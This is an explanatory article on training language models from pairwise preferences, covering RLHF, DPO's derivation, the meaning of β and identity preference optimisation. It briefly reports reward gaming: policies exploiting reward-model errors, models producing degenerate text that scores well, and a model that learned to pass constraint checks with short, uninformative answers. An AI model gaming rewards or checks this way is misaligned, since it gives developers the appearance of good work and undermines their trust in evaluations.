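# Preference strength and regularisation in training language models directly on pairwise preferences

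## What does a preference dataset record, and what is the training meant to achieve?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue a document but often rambles when asked a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows, called post-training, into supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards responses people like better; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference fine-tuning mostly shapes style and other qualities that are easier to recognise than to define.

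Each entry in a preference dataset records a prompt, two responses and which response a rater judged better. Developers train on many thousands of these comparisons. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct alignment methods omit the scoring model and the reinforcement learning, and train the language model on the pairs themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO).

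### What one record holds

The documentation of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a software tool for this kind of training, gives about the smallest possible example:

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is | blue. | green. |

Papers usually write the prompt as x, the preferred response as y_w (for "winner") and the rejected one as y_l (for "loser"). The format doesn't record the rater's reasons or how close the choice was. Unlike the sky example, most real pairs have no right answer. A typical pair is two passable replies to a request for advice, one longer and one blunter.

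Preference datasets differ in who compares the replies and what they are asked to judge. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with models built at the AI company Anthropic and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons this way, and largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. For a separate harmlessness dataset, they asked workers to pick the *more* harmful reply, so whether a label marks the better or the worse reply depends on the question the rater was asked. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a more recent dataset, for which 3,603 annotators in five countries were told to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric.

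Other datasets contain no human choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that in UltraFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores each response, and the response with the higher score is marked as preferred. A model's labels are cheap and quick to produce, but they also carry any biases in the labelling model into the data.

Each label records a person's or a model's judgement. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and found that the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. When Anthropic researchers labelled a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

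### Preference probability and log-odds

This kind of disagreement can be expressed as a preference probability, p, the chance that a rater drawn from the population, asked once, prefers the first response to the second. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way, and contrasts a contentious pair that splits raters 50/50 with a clearer one that splits them 80/20. A single label cannot distinguish the two cases. At p = 0.8, one rater in five prefers the second response, and nothing in the resulting record shows that it contradicts the majority.

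Most large datasets nevertheless hold a single judgement per pair, so nobody observes p. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of preference learning to pretrained language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to five labellers, to measure agreement. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgements per pair. Most comparisons in one of the source datasets had a single labeller, so the researchers could keep only the small remainder.

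Some datasets record several judgements per pair. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts in the relevant field, and HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators for every pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that about 39% of MultiPref's pairs show a real split over which response is better, after setting aside those where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. *ResponseRank* (2025) also trained on MultiPref, but kept only one of the four annotations, chosen at random, to imitate the way developers normally collect such data. Even four votes give only a rough estimate of p. If the true value is 0.8, the share of four raters who prefer the first response has a standard error of 0.2, and with ten raters it is still about 0.13.

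The words "drawn from the population" in the definition also matter, because p depends on the pool of raters as well as the pair of responses. A developer who hires a different pool is estimating a different number. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 MultiPref items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. These are the easier items, since across the whole dataset the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time on a five-point scale.

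It may still be better to spend the budget on single labels. Li and colleagues trained models to predict p, using either 5,000 prompts with ten labels each or 50,000 prompts with one label each. The single labels gave the lower error, with a mean squared error of 0.076 against 0.097 on Google's Gemma-2-9B. This result is only suggestive, because the training algorithm also differed between the two setups and the labels came from another language model playing randomly assigned personas. But it is plausible that a model can pool what it learns from thousands of broadly similar pairs, and so predict that about 70% of raters will favour the more cautious of two replies even though no pair is labelled 70%.

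For the mathematics of training it helps to restate p as log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), using the natural logarithm:

| Preference probability p | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the log-odds. The log-odds rise more steeply as p nears 1, adding 1.39 between 0.5 and 0.8 but 3.21 between 0.8 and 0.99, and they have no upper limit. If every pair in a dataset has only one label, every winner is unanimous, and a training method that takes the labels at face value would treat the winner's p as 1, the dangerous case in which the log-odds are unbounded.

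### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons concern two responses at a time, and a developer would like a score for each response on its own. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two scores:

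log(p/(1−p)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Solving for p gives p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose response A scores 2.0, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.2. The gap between A and B is 1.4, so the model predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to B. The gap between B and C is 0.4, so it predicts that 60% prefer B to C. These gaps add up to 1.8, so it predicts that 86% prefer A to C, without needing any data comparing the two. This additivity makes the model attractive, but it is also a strong assumption, because people's preferences may not be so consistent. Adding 10 to all three scores changes no prediction, because only the gaps matter. Comparisons therefore fix the scores only up to an added constant, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out.

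### The two-stage method

RLHF puts this formula to work. In the first stage developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, to supply the scores. For each labelled pair they compute the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and adjust the reward model to lower its average. With the scores above, a pair in which the rater chose A over B contributes a loss of 0.22. Had the rater chosen B, the loss would be 1.62, and training would push the two scores closer together. Across many such pairs the pushes balance when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the raters' choices.

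Bai and colleagues checked whether the score gaps, put through the logistic function, matched the workers' choices. On held-out helpfulness data, the resulting probabilities very accurately predicted how often workers preferred the higher-scored response. A reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident. These results suggest that the probabilities are about right on average, but they don't show whether the probability for any particular pair is right. Checking that would require asking many more people about the pair.

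The second stage trains the language model itself and is described in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning. A policy, written π, is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. As Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, the model gives a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole response, π(y|x), is the product of these probabilities. The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed starting model, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. If the user does not supply one, Hugging Face's tool uses the model as it was before training began.

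Developers then look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts from the dataset and responses that the policy itself generates. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's. To compute it, one draws responses from π and averages log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it rises as the policy concentrates on responses the reference policy would seldom have given. The regularisation coefficient β sets the price of that movement.

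The best policy depends heavily on β. In a toy case, the only possible responses are A and B, with scores 2.0 and 0.6, and the reference policy gives each half the time. With no penalty, the best policy always gives A, although one rater in five prefers B. At β = 10 it gives A 53% of the time, barely more than the reference policy does. At β = 1 it gives A 80% of the time, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.99%, which is almost the same as with no penalty.

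### What the penalty is for

The penalty mainly protects the training from the reward model's mistakes. A reward model has seen a limited range of text, mostly from models close to the reference policy, and its scores mean little outside that range. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. Bai and colleagues saw something like this when they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policy higher than the second did.

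When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty and rewarded a model for continuing passages of fiction with positive sentiment, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which scored well on sentiment but were no longer English. In their experiments the penalty was in effect part of the task, because raters judged the style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic by keeping the model close to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

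The objective rewards what raters pick, within reach of the reference policy, but that does not make it a good goal. A coding error by Ziegler and colleagues once reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to produce the lowest-rated text while staying close to natural language. Overnight it learned to continue any opening with fluent, sexually explicit text, because the labelling instructions told raters to rank such text lowest. With the correct signs, their summarisation models learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters chose those summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, and the researchers suspected that raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Whoever designs the labelling is responsible for whether raters pick what they would want on reflection.

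Fixing β also does not determine how far the model moves from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

RLHF also uses more memory than DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two. DPO starts from the same objective, with the same β and the same reference policy, but trains the policy with a loss on the labelled pairs alone. Each pair therefore matters a great deal, because it acts on the policy directly. In RLHF, a mislabelled or nearly tied pair first goes into a reward model, which can average it with similar pairs before the policy changes. This raises the questions of how far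 a given preference should move the model from its reference and what stops it from moving further.

How far training should move the model presumably depends on how much better the preferred response was, which preference datasets usually don't record. Bai and colleagues built an interface that let workers rate the strength of each preference, but they discarded the comparisons with the weakest rating and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted. That leaves the question of whether the strength of a preference can still be inferred from such data.

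## How does direct preference optimisation turn comparisons into a policy?

The second stage of RLHF is slow because it repeatedly generates responses, scores them and updates the model. But well before DPO, researchers had derived an exact formula for the policy that best balances any given reward function against the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues used that formula in reverse, starting with a policy and working out the reward function for which it would be optimal. Training then means choosing the policy whose reward function best fits the raters' choices.

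### From the objective to the loss

Take a single prompt x. The objective is the average, over responses drawn from the policy π, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref by exp(r(x, y)/β). This suggests defining a new distribution,

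π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\* itself.

The formula multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. In the toy case at β = 1, where A has a reward of 2.0 and B has a reward of 0.6, the factors are 7.39 and 1.82, which gives A its 80% probability. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

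Nobody can compute π\* directly for a language model, because Z(x) has far too many terms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which takes only two probabilities to compute. The second is still out of reach, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference the second term cancels:

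r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β [log(π\*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π\*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))] = βh

Here h is the log-ratio gap: the change in the preferred response's log-probability relative to the reference policy, minus the same change for the rejected response. In the toy case, the implicit rewards are 0.47 for A and −0.93 for B. Both are 1.53 below the original scores, so the difference between them is still 1.4.

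The last step puts βh where the reward model's loss had the difference between two scores, and puts the policy in training where the formula had π\*. The DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(βh)

A program computes the loss for each pair from four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under the policy and under the reference policy. At the start of training the two policies are the same, so h = 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, h rises to 1.39, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

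Rafailov and colleagues proved that the substitution loses nothing in principle. As long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written as an implicit reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. But the proof assumes the policy can be any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a model with a fixed number of parameters can express only some implicit rewards, so the reward behind the raters' choices may not be among them.

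The loss also no longer contains the KL penalty. The original objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy on any response it might give, while the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. The derivation therefore works best when those responses resemble what the reference policy would write. For public datasets whose responses came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their starting model on the preferred responses to bring the reference policy closer to the data.

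### What each training step does

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one pair the gradient is

−β · σ(−βh) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

where ∇ marks the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The bracket pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can also fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster.

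The factor σ(−βh) sets how much the pair counts. It equals the probability that the policy's own implicit rewards give to the wrong choice:

| βh | Weight σ(−βh) |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 |

Training gives little weight to pairs the model already separates by a wide margin and almost full weight to pairs it ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important in practice. Without it, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one could make the language model degenerate.

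"Separates" here means relative to the reference policy. Suppose the rejected response was 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one under the reference policy, and training has cut that ratio to 10. Then h is already 4.6, and at β = 1 the pair's weight is down to 0.01, even though the model would still give the rejected response 10 times as often as the preferred one.

### What the loss is minimised by

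Suppose a very large number of raters judge the same two responses, and a share p of them choose the first. Let h be the gap in favour of the first response, whichever one a given rater picked. The average loss is then

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

Its slope with respect to h is β(σ(βh) − p), which is zero when σ(βh) = p. So the loss is lowest at

h = log(p/(1−p)) / β

The difference between the policy's log-odds for the two responses and the reference policy's should equal the log-odds of the preference divided by β. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give the same result in terms of odds in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. If p is the probability that the first response is preferred to the second, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first over the second by (p/(1−p))^(1/β). RLHF has the same optimum if its reward model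 is perfect.

At p = 0.8 the raters' odds are 4 to 1. With β = 1, training should multiply the reference odds by 4, so a reference policy that was indifferent between the two responses becomes one that mirrors the raters' split. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is 4 to the 10th power, about a million:

| p | Multiplier at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
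| 0.8 | 4 | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10^19 |

These are ordinary settings. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. A factor of a million is also less strange than it looks, since a 100-token response becomes a million times more likely if the probability of each token rises by about 15%. Still, at β = 0.1 the ideal policy turns a four-to-one majority into near-unanimity. As p approaches 1, the target grows without limit, a problem IPO was designed to fix.

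The Bradley–Terry assumption allows every pair to reach its target at once, because gaps add up across pairs, as Bradley–Terry log-odds do. When the log-odds of real preferences don't add up this way, training produces a compromise, which Pukdee and colleagues characterise as the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data in KL divergence.

Trained models can end up far from the optimum. Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model from 2023, did so for 42% of pairs, or 54% after adjusting for response length. They calculated that the ideal policy would have scored 99%, or 98% with the length adjustment, taking the median over a range of values for β. They then used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a smaller open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When the loss on held-out data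 reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked incorrectly.

The size of the required gaps helps to explain this. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by a factor of 22,000, h has to reach 10 before the order flips, and at β = 0.1 the pair's loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.31. Training mostly widened the gap on pairs that were already in the right order. The models were small by today's standards and trained on one dataset, so the percentages may not hold for larger models or other data. It is also unclear whether developers should aim for the optimum. In the same experiments, a GPT-4 judge at first preferred the model's responses more often as the model's rankings improved, but later in training the responses got worse while the rankings kept improving.

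### Two readings of β

In the derivation, β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of KL divergence. In the finished loss, p = σ(βh) predicts raters' choices, and β sets how sensitive those choices are to the gap h. At β = 1, a gap of 1.39 corresponds to an 80/20 split. At β = 0.1, the same gap corresponds to 53/47, and the policy needs a gap of 13.9 to predict an 80/20 split.

On both readings a larger β means a smaller gap at the optimum, so the mathematics is consistent, but the terminology is confusing. The formula for π\* divides the reward by β, so β acts as a temperature, and raising it weakens the influence of the reward. In σ(βh) the gap is multiplied by β, so β acts as an inverse temperature, and raising it makes the predicted choices sharper. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published describes β as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty". *SP^2DPO* (2026)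 calls it a "temperature/inverse-temperature parameter". Each term fits one of the two formulas, but the label doesn't tell a newcomer whether to raise or lower β. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) introduces β as the strength of the constraint to the reference policy, but soon afterwards warns that the policy may move too far when β is large, whereas a stronger constraint should hold the policy back.

The usual derivation of DPO assumes that a score gap of 1 always shifts the raters' log-odds by 1. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lets raters be more or less noisy, so that the shift is 1 divided by a noise scale. The β in the loss then equals the weight on the KL divergence divided by the noise scale. A weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives exactly the same loss as a weight of 0.5 with a noise scale of 5, so no number of comparisons can distinguish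 them.

The warning about large β is partly right, because β also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, when h = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to h is −β/2 on every pair, so with plain gradient descent, halving β halves the first step. Kruzhilov tested the effect by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, at one fixed learning rate and several values of β. The policy barely moved at β = 0.0005, although treating β as a penalty on divergence would predict the most movement at the smallest β. KL divergence from the reference policy peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and was down to 0.54 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov attributes this to updates fading out once the gradient falls below some tolerance, with a very small β putting it below that tolerance from the beginning.

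For most users this matters less than it might seem, because the peak came at a β far below the common default of 0.1. Above the peak, a larger β kept the model closer to the reference policy, as expected if β penalises departure from that policy. Optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each step, also hide much of the effect unless β is very small. All the experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters and trained only small add-on matrices, not the full networks.

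The loss is a poor guide for choosing β because it depends only on the product βh, so halving β and doubling the gap h leaves the loss unchanged. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference policy in KL divergence, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of response quality, differed by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β, which keeps the optimum the same and stops β from changing the step size.

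### What a binary label leaves out

The formula h = log(p/(1−p))/β ties the size of the change to how lopsided the preference is, but it assumes that the data reveal p, which one label per pair cannot do. Every pair then has the same loss curve, which keeps falling as h grows, so the label shows which reply to favour but not by how much. A pair in which one reply has a slightly nicer opening starts with the same weight, one half, as a pair in which one reply gets a drug dose badly wrong. Xiao and colleagues describe this kind of feedback as "ordinal rather than cardinal", meaning that it ranks the replies without measuring the difference between them.

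One of the original DPO experiments shows how pairwise labels lose information about preference strength. To train a model to write positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2-large write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, then used a sentiment classifier to label all six pairs in each set. The classifier gave each text a probability of being positive, so the scores showed how far apart the two texts in a pair were, but the label recorded only which one scored higher. A pair scoring 0.99 and 0.02 would get the same label as a pair scoring 0.51 and 0.50.

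Training can still pick up preference strength when several raters judge the same pair. Suppose eight of ten raters choose the first response. At h = 0 each label has a weight of 0.5, so the eight outweigh the two by 4 to 1. As h grows, each of the eight labels loses weight and each of the two gains it. At βh = 1.39 the eight have a weight of 0.2 each and the two have 0.8 each, so the totals balance and h stops growing, at the correct value for p = 0.8. With a single label, no opposing label stops h from growing. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against treating one rater's vote as evidence that p = 1.

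*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that if all the choices came from one set of utilities, many samples of each comparison would recover those utilities up to an added constant. It is not obvious that comparisons are as useful when the labels come from many people who want different things.

Most datasets don't repeat comparisons, so training has to rely on similar pairs instead. The policy can pool these much as a reward model does, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt and opposing labels on similar pairs partly cancel. Overlapping comparisons also help. In the film review data, each of the four continuations appeared in three pairs, so the best won three times and the second best twice. These counts recover the ranking, but not how much better one continuation is than another.

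How well this averaging works depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, and these may not be the pairs raters would consider similar. A large enough model trained for long enough can also memorise each label separately, which stops the averaging. Methods that vary β from pair to pair try to supply the missing preference strength directly.

### Where developers use direct objectives now

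Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In a GPT-4 evaluation of Reddit post summaries, the DPO model's output beat human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with RLHF. Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe DPO and related methods as one of several training stages, usually alongside reinforcement learning.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model family, describes DPO as a way to add reasoning ability after imitation has stopped helping. The developers pair a competent response with a distinctly worse one because they think the difference in quality matters more than the quality of either response. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from the chip maker AMD, describes training on a dataset built this way, with a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning as the preferred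 response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's as the rejected one. In both recipes, the developers account for preference strength when they choose the pairs, so the responses in few pairs should be close in quality. The loss still treats all pairs alike.

When Instella's developers first applied DPO, the loss converged, but the model scored lower on benchmarks than before. Instella routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The developers had left on two mechanisms that spread the work evenly among these sub-networks, and the mechanisms' settings were meant for much higher learning rates. After the developers switched both off, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning.

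Other developers use DPO near the end of training, to refine a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning. *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, describes a final stage of online DPO, in which the model generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them. The policy still learns from pairs, but this method needs the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid. For the 70-billion-parameter version of the Swiss model Apertus, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset after reinforcement learning, then online DPO, and then a different method to align the model with a written charter.

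DPO is also used to fix specific faults. Nvidia built a DPO dataset from 2,000 mathematics and science problems to stop a model from calling tools it did not have. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that a very small amount of this training reduced such calls and also raised accuracy. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses a family of losses that adjust for the length of each response and include a length-adjusted DPO as a special case.

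*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's attempt to make its in-house model follow instructions, such as a required format, more exactly. DPO did not improve compliance, and it made responses about 1.5 times as long. The team then switched to reinforcement learning, using programs to check each constraint. Compliance rose quickly, but the model also learned to pass the checks with short, uninformative answers.

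## Why can the pull towards the reference model disappear, and how does identity preference optimisation keep it?

The DPO loss is lowest when h = log(p/(1−p))/β, so β can limit how far the policy moves only while the log-odds are finite. If every rater prefers A to B, then p = 1 and the log-odds are infinite, and dividing by β leaves them infinite. The best policy then never gives B, whether β is 0.01 or 1,000. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem and proposes a replacement, identity preference optimisation (IPO), with a target that stays finite.

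The KL penalty is still in the objective, but under the Bradley–Terry model only an infinite score gap predicts p = 1, and an infinite gap outweighs any finite penalty. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B half the time each. Dropping B altogether gives a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, so even at β = 1,000 the penalty is only 693.

The pull weakens well before p reaches 1. To keep the policy's probability of A at 80%, a developer would need β = 1 when p = 0.8, β = 3.3 when p = 0.99 and β = 5.0 when p = 0.999, and no value of β is large enough when p = 1.

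### Unanimous labels without unanimous raters

Few preferences are unanimous, but a small sample of raters often agrees, and a single label is always unanimous. If the true p is 0.8, a single rater chooses the worse response one time in five, and DPO's optimum then rules out the better one. Three raters all choose the better response with probability 0.8³, or 0.51, and ten do so about 11% of the time. Azar and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for language models, where the possible prompts and responses vastly outnumber the comparisons anyone can collect.

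This argument treats each pair separately, but in a neural network opposing labels on similar pairs partly cancel out. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, then repeating the training with some of the labels flipped. The gap between the two solutions reached 1,041 with clean labels, 114 with 5% of the labels flipped, and 64 with 20% flipped.

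Flipping 20% of the labels sets p = 0.8, for which the formula predicts a gap of 13.9 at β = 0.1. The measured gap was more than four times that, but it shrank with added noise roughly as the formula predicts. So disagreement in an ordinary dataset probably supplies some of the regularisation that single labels seem to remove. Random flips on one kind of problem are an easy case, though, because people who disagree about tone or length do so in patterns, and a large network may learn those patterns instead of averaging them out.

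### Why a separate reward model softens the problem

RLHF uses the same Bradley–Terry model, so in principle it has the same flaw. Azar and colleagues suggest that it works better in practice because reward models underfit. A reward model would need infinite scores to match unanimous labels exactly, but developers regularise it, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can still pull the policy towards the reference model. If the score gap for a unanimous pair is 3, the best policy still gives the losing response 5% of the time at β = 1 and 43% of the time at β = 10. DPO has no intermediate model to underfit, so it lacks this protection.

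Developers can also regularise DPO by stopping training early, as Azar and colleagues accept. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that developers usually run DPO for only a few epochs, or passes through the data, to limit the risk.

Xu and colleagues' equations suggest why this can work. For a single pair with one label, under idealised continuous training, βh grows only logarithmically with training time. By their formula, reaching βh = 4.60 (p = 0.99) takes about 23 times as long as reaching βh = 1.39 (p = 0.8). A short run therefore ends long before βh becomes very large, even though its optimum is infinite.

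β still matters in a short run. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) found that DPO's results depend strongly on both β and the learning rate. But early stopping is a crude substitute for a working penalty, because it stops training on every pair at the same time, whatever the pair's true p, and the best time to stop depends on the learning rate, the model and the data.

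### A general objective

To find an alternative, Azar and colleagues wrote down a family of objectives that use preference probabilities directly. Let μ be the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset, and let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. The aim is to maximise

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy in training and y′ from μ. Ψ, the Greek letter psi, stands for any function that never decreases as p rises. Each choice of Ψ sets a different value on winning a comparison.

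Choosing the log-odds for Ψ gives the RLHF objective up to a constant, which has the same optimum as DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ only subtracts a constant from r(y).

Small improvements near certainty count for a lot when measured in log-odds. Raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Azar and colleagues doubt that developers want this. They also attribute the overfitting to the log-odds having no upper limit.

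IPO instead uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, so the reward for a response is its average win probability, the chance that a rater prefers it to a response drawn from μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes IPO as the usual KL-penalised objective with an expected win probability as the reward, taking μ to be the reference policy.

Using the average win probability as the reward restores the penalty's effect, because this reward lies between 0 and 1. No policy can gain more than 1 in reward over the reference policy, so the penalty, β times the KL divergence, outweighs any gain once the divergence exceeds 1/β. The best policy's KL divergence is therefore at most 1/β, even when every rater agrees.

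### Deriving the IPO loss

Write g(y) for the average win probability of y. As with any reward, the best policy multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(g(y)/β) and rescales, so for any two responses

h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/β

One could train a policy by penalising the squared difference between the two sides, but nobody knows g. Azar and colleagues replaced the unknown difference with the label itself. Let I be 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 if the rater prefers y′. The loss becomes the average of

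(h(y, y′) − I/β)²

Substituting I for g(y) − g(y′) works only across the whole distribution, not for each pair. If raters are evenly split between two equally good responses, for example, I averages 0.5 while g(y) − g(y′) = 0. The gap h is a number that depends on y minus a number that depends on y′. When the square is multiplied out, each of these numbers multiplies a label averaged over all the opponents drawn from μ, and g measures that average. Azar and colleagues proved that the two losses differ only by a constant if y and y′ are drawn independently from μ.

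Each record can enter this loss in two orders. With the preferred response first, I = 1 and the gap is h. With the rejected response first, I = 0 and the gap is −h. Averaging the two gives

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the IPO loss for one record is

(h − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target is h = 5, where the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are about 148 times what they were under the reference policy. If h goes above 5, the loss rises again and training brings h back down. For a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as h increases.

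### How the two targets compare

When a share p of raters choose the first response, the average IPO loss is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β). For two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the two methods give:

| p | DPO target, log(p/(1−p)) | IPO target, (2p−1)/2 | DPO policy's probability for the first response | IPO policy's probability for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
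| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Much of the difference between the last two columns comes from using the same β for both methods, although β means something different in each. IPO matches DPO on the 80/20 pair if its β is cut to 0.22. It then gives the first response 61% of the time at p = 0.6, close to DPO's 60%. At p = 0.99 IPO gives it 91% of the time, compared with 99% for DPO, and IPO's figure is still 91% at p = 1. After this adjustment, the two methods give almost the same results for moderate preferences and differ mainly on near-unanimous ones.

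IPO barely distinguishes a 99/1 preference from a unanimous one. This is sensible if the difference is sampling noise, but less so if 1% of raters misread the question and the rejected response contained a dangerous error.

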